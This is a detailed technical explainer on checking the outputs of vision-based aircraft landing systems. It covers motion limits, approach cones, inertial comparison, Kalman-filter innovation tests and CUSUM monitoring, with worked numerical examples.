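# Flight-dynamics and temporal plausibility checks on camera outputs during aircraft approach

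## What does the camera report during an approach, and what can be checked?

A vision-based landing system uses a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway. A neural network, a program that has learned from labelled examples, finds the runway in each image, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's shape and location in the image. The system's report for one frame, called a vision output, can be a runway detection, the positions of runway features in the image, or the aircraft's position computed from them. Neural networks sometimes mark a runway where there is none, or put a real one in the wrong place. A plausibility check rejects a vision output if it implies motion that the aircraft could not have made or that conflicts with the motion its instruments measured.

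Aircraft can already land using radio signals. The Instrument Landing System (ILS) sends guidance beams from beside the runway, and satellite navigation with correction signals does much the same job without those beams. In *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, Thys, Macabiau and colleagues explain that engineers also want a camera because interference around airports can degrade or interrupt satellite signals, and because the older ground stations are being reduced to a minimum network. A camera transmits nothing, and radio interference does not affect it.

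### The final approach

On final approach, an aircraft lines up with the runway and descends along a glide path, an imaginary line that slopes up from the runway, usually at about 3 degrees. The near end of the runway is called the runway threshold, which is unrelated to the statistical threshold above which a check rejects an output. Aircraft normally touch down a few hundred metres past the runway threshold. For precision approaches, which have vertical as well as sideways guidance, Thys and colleagues put the start of the final segment about 7 nautical miles from the runway threshold. The segment ends at the decision altitude, where the crew either continues to land or climbs away.

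In the example approach, an aircraft flies the last 3 nautical miles (5,556 m) at 70 m/s down a 3 degree path. It reaches the runway threshold after 79 seconds, and a camera that takes 6 frames a second records about 476 images. The sink rate is 70 × sin 3°, or 3.7 m/s. Between frames, the aircraft moves 11.7 m forward and 0.6 m down.

The runway in the example is 45 m wide and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. An object's width in the image is roughly its real width times the focal length, divided by its distance from the camera. The near end of the runway is therefore 16 pixels wide at the start of the approach and 162 pixels wide at 0.3 nautical miles, so a one-pixel error matters much more early in the approach than late.

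### From image to guidance

The Swiss company Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied one such system together and flew a prototype on a Cessna 182 in Florida in March 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in enough detail to trace a single image through it.

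The camera delivers six 12.3-megapixel images a second. A first neural network searches the whole image and draws a tight box around each runway it finds, and a conventional program, the tracker, links the boxes from frame to frame. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out an area three times the size of the box and rescales it to 128 × 128 pixels. A second network then works out the geometry from this smaller image.

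The second network outputs six numbers. Two are the coordinates of the vanishing point, where the long edges of the runway would meet if extended. Three are angles that describe how the runway leans in the image and how widely its edges spread. The last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the runway threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues considered using the four runway corners instead but decided against it because trees can hide a corner, and because the height estimate depends on the angle between the runway's edges, so a small error in locating one corner causes a large error in height. To estimate uncertainty, the system runs each image through four copies of the network, trained from different random starting points. The more their outputs differ, the larger the uncertainty it attaches to the result.

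A closed formula uses the six numbers to compute the pose, which is the aircraft's position (three numbers) and orientation (three numbers) relative to the runway. The formula also needs the runway's true width, which the system looks up in an onboard database, because a single camera cannot distinguish a wide runway far away from a narrow one close by. In the example approach, a runway 30 m wide at 3,704 m would span the same 16 pixels as the 45 m runway at 5,556 m.

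A filter then smooths the sequence of poses, because individual poses are noisy. The result goes to the pilot's display or the autopilot as a position and as horizontal and vertical deviations from the glide path, much like those from an ILS receiver.

Two features of this design affect any plausibility check. Both networks process single frames, with no information about earlier frames or the aircraft's movement; only the conventional software after them takes time into account. The filter that smoothed the pose used no inertial data or record of the pilot's control inputs, because the designers wanted the output to depend on images alone. This kept the system independent of other equipment, but left the filter with no separate measurement of the aircraft's motion to compare with the camera-based pose.

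The system was meant for daylight, for distances between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway threshold, and for effective glide angles between 2.5 and 8 degrees. In the example approach that range covers 45 seconds and about 270 frames. It is a 2021 design, and later work has changed parts of it while keeping the general plan:

- Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, went back to locating the runway's corners, each with its own uncertainty. Their best network had a mean error of half a pixel on validation images, and all of the networks ran at 30 to 60 frames a second on a consumer laptop.
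- Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, a collection of about 110,000 synthetic runway images, assume three stages modelled directly on Daedalean's: detection, features, pose. Their approach runs from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold.
- Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, detect corners and edge lines together in one network. Late in the approach the near corners slip out of the picture while the edges stay partly in view. They measured how well the network finds the lines and left the effect on pose for later work.
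- Thys and colleagues combine the camera with inertial sensors and a barometric altimeter, as a second navigation system that takes over when satellite navigation fails.

The FAA has also continued its work, though *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) is about a hypothetical system that steers the aircraft along the runway after touchdown.

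### Measuring motion without looking outside

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains gyroscopes, which measure how fast the aircraft rotates, and accelerometers, which measure specific force. Specific force is the acceleration from all forces except gravity, roughly what a passenger feels as a push from the seat. The IMU needs no outside signal, so neither fog nor a painted marking on the ground can affect it.

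An inertial navigation system (INS) is an IMU plus the computation that adds up its measurements over time. Summing the rotation rates gives attitude. Summing the accelerometer readings, corrected for gravity, gives velocity, and summing again gives position. Errors add up as well. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, about a thousandth of gravity, that alone puts the position off by 5 mm after one second and by about 31 m, most of the width of the runway, after the 79 seconds of the example approach. An INS therefore measures the aircraft's movement very well over a few seconds but gets steadily less accurate over minutes. It also cannot locate the runway. Each camera frame gives a new position relative to the runway, which is noisy but has no accumulated drift.

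Engineers usually combine the two in a Kalman filter, which maintains an estimate of the aircraft's state and of how uncertain that estimate is. At each step, the filter predicts the next state from a model of the motion or from the inertial measurements, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

The innovation is the camera's measurement minus the filter's prediction. Suppose the filter estimates that the aircraft is 2,000 m from the runway threshold, moving at 70 m/s. It predicts a distance of 1,988 m one frame later, but the camera reports 1,960 m, so the innovation is −28 m. If the typical error is 10 m for the prediction and 30 m for the camera, the filter gives the camera a weight of one tenth and moves its estimate about 3 m, to 1,985 m. The two errors combine to about 32 m, so an innovation of −28 m is unremarkable. If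 the camera had reported 1,700 m, the innovation would have been −288 m, about nine times the combined error. A designer would want the filter to discard that report rather than average it in, and the innovation test gives an exact rule for deciding this.

Balduzzi and colleagues briefly note that the innovation's statistics over time can help verify that the filter's assumptions still hold. Thys and colleagues base their camera navigation on a filter of the same family. The camera supplies a line of sight, the direction from the camera to a landmark, for each runway landmark with known coordinates, and the filter compares it with the predicted direction. The barometric altimeter stabilizes the vertical channel, where an INS alone performs poorly.

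### Where false outputs come from

An honest error is a mistake the vision system makes when nobody is interfering. A scene attack changes what is physically in front of the camera, such as markings or lights on the ground. A feed attack alters the image data on its way from the camera to the vision software.

The system made several errors on the Florida flights. While cruising between two airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which resembled a runway with its two ends. On two approaches, a parallel runway came into view before the intended one, and the system never established a track on its target. Its uncertainty was very high, and it correctly gave no guidance. On another approach, the runway width in the database was slightly off, so the system underestimated both its distance and its height, while the glide angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite track. This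 last case is awkward because the network functioned correctly. A width that is 10 per cent too small makes every distance 10 per cent too small but leaves all the angles right.

A plausibility check can use only the outputs, not their cause. It can fail by discarding a vision output that was accurate enough to use (a nuisance rejection) or by accepting one that was dangerously wrong (a missed detection).

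### One image, or many

Some false outputs can be detected from a single frame. The runway is a rectangle of known size, so not every set of four points in an image can be a view of it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) outlines a landing system that, after the network reports four corners, checks whether they are geometrically consistent and whether the runway is the expected one.

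Valentin and colleagues turned the geometric question into a statistical test borrowed from satellite navigation, where a receiver with more satellites in view than it needs can use the extra measurements to detect a faulty satellite. Four runway corners, with two image coordinates each, give eight numbers. A pose has six, so two are left over for checking. The software finds the pose that best fits the corners, projects the real runway back into the image from that pose, and measures how far each projected corner lies from the reported one. It scales these gaps, called residuals, by the network's predicted uncertainties, then squares and sums them. If those uncertainties are accurate, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution, which the designer can use to set a threshold for any acceptable false-alarm rate.

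In one failure they show, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No pose could fit both that position and the near corners, so the residuals grew and the test flagged the output. When they shifted points by 184 m across the validation images, the faulty cases were clearly separated from the normal ones. But 184 m is a large error, and the result doesn't show how small a shift the test would catch.

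The test detects errors only when they make the corners inconsistent with one another, a limitation that Valentin and colleagues point out. If the pixel errors are perfectly correlated, the corners can be wrong but still consistent, and the residuals vanish. For example, a small sideways shift of all four corners looks almost exactly like a slight turn of the camera. A clear view of the wrong runway also passes if its dimensions match. The test cannot be applied to Daedalean's six-number description, because all six numbers are needed to determine the six-number pose, leaving no extra measurements to check it against.

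Multiple frames provide redundancy that a single frame lacks. Mechanics limits how quickly a heavy aircraft can change its motion, and the runway does not move, so each vision output constrains the next. Temporal checks use this constraint in three ways.

Motion limits are used to check whether any aircraft of this type could have moved as the outputs imply. If the reported position jumps 200 m sideways between two frames of the example approach, the implied speed is 1,200 m/s, which is enough to reject the outputs without further evidence.

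Comparing the camera output with inertial data is a stricter check than applying motion limits, because it tests whether the aircraft actually moved as the output indicates. An airliner can easily drift sideways at 2 m/s, so a camera output showing that drift would pass the motion limits. But if the INS shows the aircraft tracking straight down the centreline during the same seconds, at least one of the two is wrong.

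Feature tracking follows the runway's corners, edges or bounding box in the image from frame to frame and tests whether they shift and grow as features fixed to the ground would when seen from a descending aircraft. Daedalean's tracker does a simple version of this when it decides whether a new detection belongs to a runway it is already following.

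## Which aircraft motions are impossible on approach?

A check based on motion limits needs no sensor besides the camera. The designer supplies a few numerical limits for the aircraft type and the kind of approach, and the software rejects any vision output that violates them. The software can check limits on a landing aircraft's position and orientation from a single pose, but it needs at least two poses to check limits on how quickly these change.

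### The approach cone

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version of the image collection that Bougacha and colleagues later enlarged. To set which camera positions count as a landing when generating images, it defines a "generic landing approach cone" with its tip at the aiming point, the painted target 300 m past the runway threshold. An aircraft is in the cone if it is 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, on a path angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and within 4 degrees of the centreline to either side. The cone also limits yaw (heading relative to the runway) and roll to 10 degrees either way, and pitch to between 8 degrees nose-down and level. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same numbers as the conditions in which a landing system has to work.

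This cone is a very loose plausibility check at the far end. Its half-width is the distance times tan 4°, or 389 m at 3 nautical miles, which is more than eight times the width of the runway in the example approach. At that distance, the cone allows heights from 213 m to 369 m. If the aircraft were on the centreline, an output that placed it 300 m to one side would pass the check for the first 18 seconds inside the cone. The half-width narrows to 10 m at 0.08 nautical miles, when the aircraft is already over the runway.

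The attitude limits are too tight in places. In a crosswind, the pilot points the nose into the wind to keep the aircraft tracking the centreline (crabbing), then straightens it just before touchdown. Cappi and colleagues list both manoeuvres as scenarios to add to the cone. At 70 m/s, a crosswind of about 12 m/s (24 knots) requires a crab angle of 10 degrees, so in any stronger crosswind the cone would reject accurate outputs from a well-flown approach. The pitch range also excludes nose-up attitudes, although airliners commonly fly the final approach with the nose slightly raised.

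Other envelopes differ considerably. Bougacha and colleagues concluded that the first version's cone sampling produced unrealistic landings, and they made the roll limit depend on distance. The envelope in the *Daedalean / FAA VLS Project Report*, for the light-aircraft system that flew in Florida, allows steeper paths, wider lateral angles and more yaw, but covers a shorter stretch of the approach.

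| | Ducoffe and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues | Daedalean and the FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08–3 NM from aiming point | 280–6,000 m from runway threshold | 0.3–2 NM from runway threshold |
| Path angle | 2.2–3.8° | 1.8–5.2° | 2.5–8° |
| Lateral angle | ±4° | ±3° | ±5° |
| Half-width, far end and near end | 389 m, 10 m | 314 m, 15 m | 499 m, 224 m |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24°, then ±18.5° inside 2,500 m | ±30° |
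| Roll | ±10° | ±30°, then ±15° inside 4,500 m and ±10° inside 2,500 m | ±30° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° | up to 20° |

The light-aircraft envelope still extends 224 m to each side at its near end because Daedalean measured the lateral angle from a point 2 km beyond the runway threshold.

Bougacha and colleagues also added a tolerance band around their cone because they render the same scene from several map and simulator sources, whose positions for a given runway differ by a few metres. A pose near the edge can therefore be inside the cone according to one source and outside it according to another. A check in flight has the same problem when the aircraft flies along the edge of the envelope, because ordinary vision error will move successive outputs back and forth across that edge.

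To test a vision output, the software has to check the pose estimated from the camera's images against the cone. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a working cone check for a runway detector, but they assumed that position would come from a GPS-like sensor and attitude from an IMU-like one. Their check could therefore establish that the aircraft was somewhere the detector was meant to work, but it could not detect blur, fog or noise added to the test images, because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same.

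Dario and colleagues also found that only 7,868 of 12,212 LARD training images, about 64 per cent, were inside the cone meant to define them. This may be because Ducoffe and colleagues generated the values by adding normally distributed noise to the middle of each range, which can push some values outside it. If five independent values each stay within range 91 or 92 per cent of the time, all five do so only about 64 per cent of the time. Similarly, several limits that each cause an acceptable rate of nuisance rejections can cause too many when combined.

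### What pilots should do and what aircraft can do

Published limits on speed, sink rate and bank mostly come from the rules for a stabilized approach, one that needs only small corrections from a certain height down to landing. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Approach Hazards Overview* (2000) recommends an airspeed between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, a sink rate of at most 1,000 feet per minute (5.1 m/s), and only small changes of heading and pitch. Airbus's *Flying Stabilized Approaches* (2006) tells the monitoring pilot to call out an airspeed more than 5 knots below or 10 knots above the target, a sink rate above 1,000 feet per minute, or a bank of more than 7 degrees. For light aircraft, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) recommends the same sink-rate limit and an airspeed at most 10 knots above the reference speed.

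The example approach sinks at about 720 feet per minute, well under the limit of 1,000. The FAA's rule of thumb for general-aviation pilots on a 3 degree path, five times the groundspeed in knots, gives 680. On the 8 degree path at the top of Daedalean's range, an aircraft has to fly slower than about 71 knots over the ground to stay under the limit. A small Cessna can fly that slowly, but an airliner at 70 m/s would sink at about 1,900 feet per minute, so each aircraft type needs its own values.

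These rules apply from 1,000 feet above the airfield in cloud or poor visibility, and from 500 feet in visual conditions. If the example aircraft aims for a point 300 m past the runway threshold, it starts at almost exactly 1,000 feet and passes 500 feet with 37 seconds to go. A camera-based system needs the runway to be visible, so it will mostly operate under the 500-foot rule. The crew may therefore still be slowing down or lining up during the first half of the approach.

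Aircraft can also exceed the stabilized-approach limits. Airbus lists extremes from real unstabilized approaches: 40 degrees of bank, a sink rate of 2,200 feet per minute, 70 knots above the reference speed, and a heading 20 degrees off the runway's as the aircraft passed the height at which it should have been stable. Citing Flight Safety Foundation data, Airbus names the decision to continue an unstabilized approach as a causal factor in 40 per cent of approach-and-landing accidents. A check that rejected vision outputs outside the stabilized limits would discard accurate outputs on these flights, such as a real sink rate of 2,000 feet per minute that the crew needs to know about.

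A check meant to find impossible motion needs limits beyond what bad flying can produce. The tight limits would still make a reasonable safety rule for the approach as a whole. Below 500 feet, a false output and a badly flown approach both call for a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away, so an automatic landing system could break off after any breach without working out the cause. However, this rule would not identify camera errors, and a limit set slightly too tight would cause unnecessary go-arounds.

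Speed limits must also allow for wind, because pilots fly by airspeed while the camera records movement over the ground. In a 15 m/s headwind, an aircraft with an airspeed of 70 m/s approaches the runway at 55 m/s.

### How far can the aircraft move off its predicted path?

An aircraft turns by banking, which tilts the wings' lift sideways. In a steady turn without climbing or sinking, the sideways acceleration is *g* tan φ, where φ is the bank angle and *g* is 9.81 m/s². At 10 degrees of bank it is 1.73 m/s². If the software has predicted a straight path and the aircraft banks instead, then after *t* seconds the aircraft is off that path by

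½ × *g* tan φ × *t*².

This comes to 2.4 cm over one frame of the example approach (a sixth of a second) and about 22 m, half the width of the runway, over 5 seconds. The table gives the same distances for other bank angles, along with the load factor (lift divided by weight) and the rate at which the heading changes.

| Bank angle | Load factor | Turn rate at 70 m/s | Off path after one frame | After 1 s | After 5 s |
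|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7° (Airbus callout) | 1.01 | 1.0°/s | 1.7 cm | 0.6 m | 15 m |
| 10° (LARD cone) | 1.02 | 1.4°/s | 2.4 cm | 0.9 m | 22 m |
| 30° (Daedalean and the FAA) | 1.15 | 4.6°/s | 7.9 cm | 2.8 m | 71 m |
| 40° (worst reported by Airbus) | 1.31 | 6.7°/s | 11 cm | 4.1 m | 103 m |

The displacement depends only on the bank angle and the time, so it is the same for a light aircraft. The turn rate also depends on speed, and doubles at 35 m/s. An aircraft can move a similar distance vertically. Pulling up to a load factor of 1.2 with the wings level accelerates it upwards at about 2 m/s², which moves it 25 m in 5 seconds. All of these figures are somewhat high, since an aircraft takes time to roll. If it took 2 seconds to reach 10 degrees of bank, the 5-second displacement would fall from 22 m to 14 m. Gusts can increase the displacement, because they can push an aircraft sideways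 without any bank.

Vision errors are far larger than 2.4 cm. On the first approach in Florida, the guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite track most of the way. The lateral angle is measured from a point 2 km beyond the runway threshold, so 0.3 degrees is 30 m sideways at 2 nautical miles and 13 m at 0.3 nautical miles. The satellite position had an assumed uncertainty of 10 m, which may account for some of the difference. However, the comparison used filtered guidance, and the raw network estimates were less certain.

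Over one frame, noise in the vision output limits how tight the check can be. The aircraft can stray only 2.4 cm in that time, but the check must still allow for metres of vision error, so halving the permitted bank angle would make no practical difference. Over longer intervals, the aircraft's freedom to manoeuvre becomes the main limit. At 10 degrees of bank, the possible displacement exceeds a 13 m vision error after about 4 seconds and a 30 m error after about 6. Beyond that, a better camera helps less and less, and only knowledge of how the aircraft actually accelerated would tighten the check.

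The calculation so far assumes that the software knows the aircraft's velocity. If it has only the camera, it has to estimate velocity from earlier outputs, which adds more noise. Take three sideways positions *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂, equally spaced in time by Δ*t*. The acceleration they imply is

(*x*₂ − 2*x*₁ + *x*₀) / Δ*t*².

If each position has an independent error of size σ, the error in this acceleration is √6 σ / Δ*t*². With σ at 13 m and consecutive frames, that is about 1,100 m/s², far too large to detect a breach of the 1.73 m/s² limit. With positions 5 seconds apart, the error drops to 1.3 m/s², but the test then needs 10 seconds of data. In practice, consecutive vision errors are partly alike, and the shared part cancels in the subtraction, so the actual frame-to-frame error is smaller than this estimate. A constant error cancels completely, so the test cannot detect it.

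### Jumps, reversals and closing speeds

A 200 m sideways jump between frames fails even with a 60 m allowance for vision error. Reversals also stand out because they imply very high acceleration. If the output moves 100 m to the right in one second and 100 m back in the next, the implied acceleration is 200 m/s², while independent 13 m errors in positions measured one second apart account for only about 32 m/s².

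The aircraft's closing speed on the runway is harder to test early in the approach. Suppose the software judged distance only from the width of the runway's near end in the image. An error of half a pixel, about the mean corner error that Valentin and colleagues measured, would change the distance by 170 m at 3 nautical miles but by only 1.7 m at 0.3 nautical miles. Two independent errors of that size would leave the closing speed uncertain by 48 m/s over 5 seconds at 3 nautical miles, and by 2.4 m/s over 1 second at 0.3 nautical miles. Software that fits the whole runway outline should do better. Even with the crude method, an output that implied 300 m/s would be recognizable as impossible within 5 seconds, from the start of the approach. One that implied 90 m/s would pass at any range, because an aircraft can close at that speed if it is flying too fast or has a strong tailwind.

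Gaps in the camera's output weaken all of these tests. On some of the Florida approaches, the pilot deliberately turned hard and the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The prototype computer was slow, so the runway detector ran only every 1.4 seconds, and the software extrapolated from the rotation of the image in between. After 3 seconds without a detection, an aircraft at 30 degrees of bank could be 25 m off its predicted path. After 10 seconds, even 10 degrees of bank could put it 87 m off, so the check has to accept almost any nearby runway when detection resumes.

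Slow errors can pass the checks even without a gap in the camera outputs. A false output can drift sideways by 45 m, the full width of the runway, in just over 10 seconds while implying no more than 10 degrees of bank, first one way and then the other. An output that is wrong by a constant amount from its first frame implies no extra motion, so only the cone could reject it, and the cone is hundreds of metres wide when the aircraft is far out. If the runway width in the database is 10 per cent too small, the closing speed appears to be 63 m/s instead of 70, a difference that could also result from a 7 m/s headwind.

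## How are inertial measurements used to test a camera output?

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures the aircraft's actual motion, so the software can predict where the runway should appear in the next image and compare the vision output with that prediction. This check can be stricter than motion limits, which have to allow for every manoeuvre the aircraft might fly. For example, the 45 m sideways drift that passed the motion limits would conflict with the gyroscope readings if the aircraft had never banked.

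### Predicting how the image shifts

When an aircraft pitches or yaws, the camera turns with it and the whole scene slides across the image. Near the middle of the picture, the shift in pixels is about

*f* tan(*ω* Δ*t*),

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *ω* is the rotation rate and Δ*t* is the time between frames. At 5 degrees a second, the camera in the example approach turns 0.83 degrees between frames, and the scene shifts by 29 pixels. The shift is the same for near and distant objects. Roll turns the image about its centre instead, so at the same rate a point 500 pixels from the centre moves about 7 pixels.

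Forward motion changes the image much less at long range. At 3 nautical miles, the near end of the runway widens by 0.03 pixels from one frame to the next. Almost all the movement between frames at that distance comes from rotation, and a check has to remove that movement before testing anything else. One pixel there covers 2.8 m, so software that ignored rotation would mistake a 29-pixel shift for a sideways jump of 81 m.

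Gyroscopes are easily accurate enough to test a camera output. *Accuracy bounds of inertial-vision aircraft guidance during a precision approach* (2025), on guiding airliners with a camera when satellite signals fail, uses an IMU that drifts about 0.01 degrees an hour. Over the 79 seconds of the example approach, that drift moves the predicted runway by less than a hundredth of a pixel. With a much cheaper gyroscope that drifts 10 degrees an hour, the prediction would be off by nearly 8 pixels at the end of the approach, but by only 0.02 pixels from one frame to the next.

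The camera's mounting can cause larger errors than the gyroscopes. If the camera points 0.1 degrees away from the direction stored in the software, every predicted position is wrong by 3.5 pixels. This error cancels when the check compares the runway's shift between two frames, but not when it compares the runway's position in the image.

### Predicting where the aircraft is

The accelerometers supply the change in velocity and position. At each step, the software uses the attitude from the gyroscopes to convert the measured specific force **f** from the aircraft's axes to the runway's, adds gravity **g**, and sums the result:

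**a** = *C* **f** + **g**

**v** ← **v** + **a** Δ*t*

**p** ← **p** + **v** Δ*t* + ½ **a** Δ*t*²

Here *C* is the rotation matrix between the two sets of axes, **v** is velocity, **p** is position, and Δ*t* is now the interval between inertial readings. The position update uses the velocity from before the step. An IMU typically delivers at least a hundred readings a second, so the software repeats the calculation many times between camera frames.

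If the estimated attitude is tilted by 0.06 degrees, the conversion makes about 0.01 m/s² of gravity appear as horizontal acceleration. If this error stays constant, the position is off by ½ × 0.01 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds. The table compares this position error with the distance an aircraft could stray during an unmeasured 10 degree bank, and with the effect of a 0.1 m/s error in the starting velocity.

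| Time since the last correction | Unmeasured 10° bank | Acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² | Velocity error of 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 2.4 cm | 0.14 mm | 1.7 cm |
| 1 s | 0.9 m | 0.5 cm | 10 cm |
| 5 s | 22 m | 0.12 m | 0.5 m |
| 10 s | 87 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |

After 5 seconds, the acceleration error leaves 0.12 m of uncertainty in the predicted position, compared with 22 m when the bank is not measured. Both uncertainties grow with the square of the time, so their ratio stays at about 170. Error in the starting velocity adds more uncertainty than the acceleration error for the first 20 seconds, but the prediction is still accurate to about half a metre after 5 seconds.

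Vision noise still dominates between consecutive frames, so the gain matters only over several seconds. The false output that drifted 45 m in 10 seconds now conflicts with a prediction uncertain by about 1 m, and vision noise of 13 to 30 m limits the check. Gaps in the camera's output also do less harm, because the software can still predict the runway's position closely after 10 seconds without it.

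An INS measures only changes, so its starting position and velocity must come from satellite navigation or earlier vision outputs. If those vision outputs were all 30 m too far left, the prediction also starts 30 m too far left, and later outputs with the same error will agree with it.

### The innovation test

A Kalman filter turns the comparison into a test with a calculable threshold. Suppose the latest vision output is **z**, a list of *m* numbers, and the filter's predicted state is **x̂**, which includes position, velocity and attitude. The camera model *h* converts that state into the output the camera should produce. The innovation is

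**ν** = **z** − *h*(**x̂**).

How large an innovation is normal depends on the errors of both the prediction and the camera. The filter describes each set of errors with a covariance matrix, which records how large the errors typically are and which of them tend to occur together. With *P* for the covariance of the predicted state and *R* for that of the camera's errors, the covariance of the innovation is

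*S* = *H P H*ᵀ + *R*.

The matrix *H* states how much each number in the output changes for a small change in each part of the state. It converts the prediction's uncertainty into the camera's units, so that the two can be added. The test statistic is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures the innovation relative to its expected spread:

*d*² = **ν**ᵀ *S*⁻¹ **ν**.

If the errors are Gaussian and both covariances are correct, *d*² follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* degrees of freedom and averages *m*. By chance, one frame in a hundred will have a *d*² above 6.6 for an output of one number, 9.2 for two numbers, and 20.1 for the eight coordinates of four runway corners.

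In Section 1's distance example, the typical error was 10 m for the prediction and 30 m for the camera, so *S* is 10² + 30², or 1,000 m². The innovation of −28 m gives a *d*² of 0.8, which passes. The innovation of −288 m gives a *d*² of 83, which fails at any reasonable threshold.

When the camera output contains more than one quantity, the test also uses the correlation between their errors. A camera measures the angle down to the runway well but the distance badly, so an output that puts the aircraft too far away usually also puts it too high. Suppose the innovation's standard deviation is 60 m in distance and 3 m in height, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two. Separate limits on distance and height would treat an output 60 m too far and 3 m too high the same as one 60 m too far and 3 m too low, but *d*² is 1.0 for the first and 40 for the second.

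When an output fails, the filter skips the correction and continues on its inertial prediction until the next frame. *P* grows in the meantime, so the test gradually accepts larger discrepancies.

The test depends on *R*, which in many designs comes from the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. If the network in the example estimated its error at 15 m when it was really 30 m, the harmless −28 m innovation would score 2.4 instead of 0.8. Valentin and colleagues warn that systematically understated errors inflate a chi-squared statistic until the alerts make a system unusable. Understated errors are more dangerous when outputs pass the test, because the filter in the example would give each output a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.10.

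Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues at Airbus (2026) found a case where this could happen. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, they trained a network to predict a covariance for each runway corner it locates. In conditions like those in training, the covariances matched the actual errors well, and the errors were close to Gaussian. But on a foggy approach to Charlotte, the network failed in several frames and the covariances did not consistently grow. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that a filter would give such outputs too much weight, and they list navigation-level integrity checks among the possible safeguards. An innovation test can provide part of that check because its prediction comes from inertial data, which fog does not affect. However, it has to detect the failure from the size of the innovation, because the reported uncertainty does not reliably increase.

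### Small errors that persist

A test on single frames is poor at finding small errors. If a sideways output has a standard deviation of 13 m and the threshold rejects one good frame in a thousand, a frame fails only when the innovation exceeds 43 m. With a sudden 13 m error in the output, each frame would have only about a 1 per cent chance of failing.

The error shows up more clearly over many frames, since random errors partly cancel and a constant one does not. One way to use this is to add up the last *N* values of *d*²:

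*T* = *d*²₁ + *d*²₂ + … + *d*²_N.

For good outputs with independent errors, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution with *N* × *m* degrees of freedom. In the example, 5 seconds of flight contain 30 frames, and the threshold for *T* at the same one-in-a-thousand false-alarm rate is 59.7. A steady 13 m error pushes *T* above this threshold just under half the time. Squaring discards the sign of each innovation, which is useful evidence when every output is off to the same side. Averaging the 30 innovations before squaring raises the chance of detection to about 99 per cent.

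A fixed window has to be chosen in advance, and a short one misses the smallest errors while a long one reacts slowly to larger ones. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which comes from industrial quality control, has no fixed window. It divides each innovation by its standard deviation to get a value *s*, subtracts an allowance *κ*, and keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

*G* ← max(0, *G* + *s* − *κ*).

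The software raises an alarm when the running total *G* exceeds a limit. It subtracts an allowance from each value before adding it to the total. With an allowance of 0.5, successive values of 1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9 bring *G* to 0.7, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. The errors in good outputs average zero, so the allowance tends to lower the total. A steady error of one standard deviation raises it by about 0.5 per frame. A second total, with the sign reversed, detects errors in the opposite direction.

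With a limit of 10, this pair of totals would raise a false alarm about once in 70,000 frames, or about once in 150 approaches like the example. It would detect the 13 m error after about 20 frames on average, a little over 3 seconds. A single-frame test with the same false-alarm rate would need about 2,400 frames, five times as many as the whole approach contains.

These figures assume independent errors. Real vision errors are partly correlated from frame to frame, so 30 frames provide less evidence than calculated, and the threshold has to allow for that.

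The filter can also hide a persistent error, because each accepted output pulls the prediction towards it. Suppose the filter gives every frame a weight of one tenth and a false output drifts away at 1 m/s. The innovation settles at only 1.7 m, far below the 13 m noise, while the position estimate follows the output, which is 45 m off after 45 seconds. With a weight of one hundredth, the innovation would grow towards 17 m and CUSUM could detect it. An accurate INS justifies the smaller weight. A designer can also test the output against a second prediction that no camera output has corrected for the past 10 seconds. Neither method helps against a drift of 0.1 m/s, which adds up to 8 m over the whole approach, if the INS velocity could itself be wrong by that much.

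Satellite navigation has long used accumulated innovations. Thys and colleagues cite work that extends AIME, a monitor that averages a filter's innovations over time, to several optical sensors. They also cite a survey, *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022), for the view that methods taken directly from satellite navigation generally suit cameras less well, partly because engineers have few statistics on how vision errors behave. A more thorough alternative is to solve for all the states in a time window at once, but *GNSS/non-GNSS Sensor Fusion for Resilience* (2021), a presentation for the European Space Agency, describes the computing load as unmanageable in real use.

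### Testing in the image or testing the pose

The innovation can be a difference in pixels or in metres. To get a difference in pixels, the software uses the predicted pose to project the runway's surveyed corners into the image and compares them with the corners the network found. To get a difference in metres, it computes a position from the network's corners and compares it with the predicted position.

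The choice usually depends on how the designer connects the camera to the filter. In a loosely coupled system, the vision software computes a pose on its own and passes it to the filter. In a tightly coupled system, the filter receives the image features themselves, such as corner positions or lines of sight.

At long range, the chi-squared test is better suited to errors measured in the image, in pixels, than to errors in metres, because it assumes Gaussian errors. Pixel errors are roughly symmetrical, but the distance errors they cause are skewed. For example, at 3 nautical miles, where the near end of the runway spans 16 pixels, measuring it 3 pixels too narrow overestimates the distance by 1,260 m, while measuring it 3 pixels too wide underestimates the distance by only 870 m.

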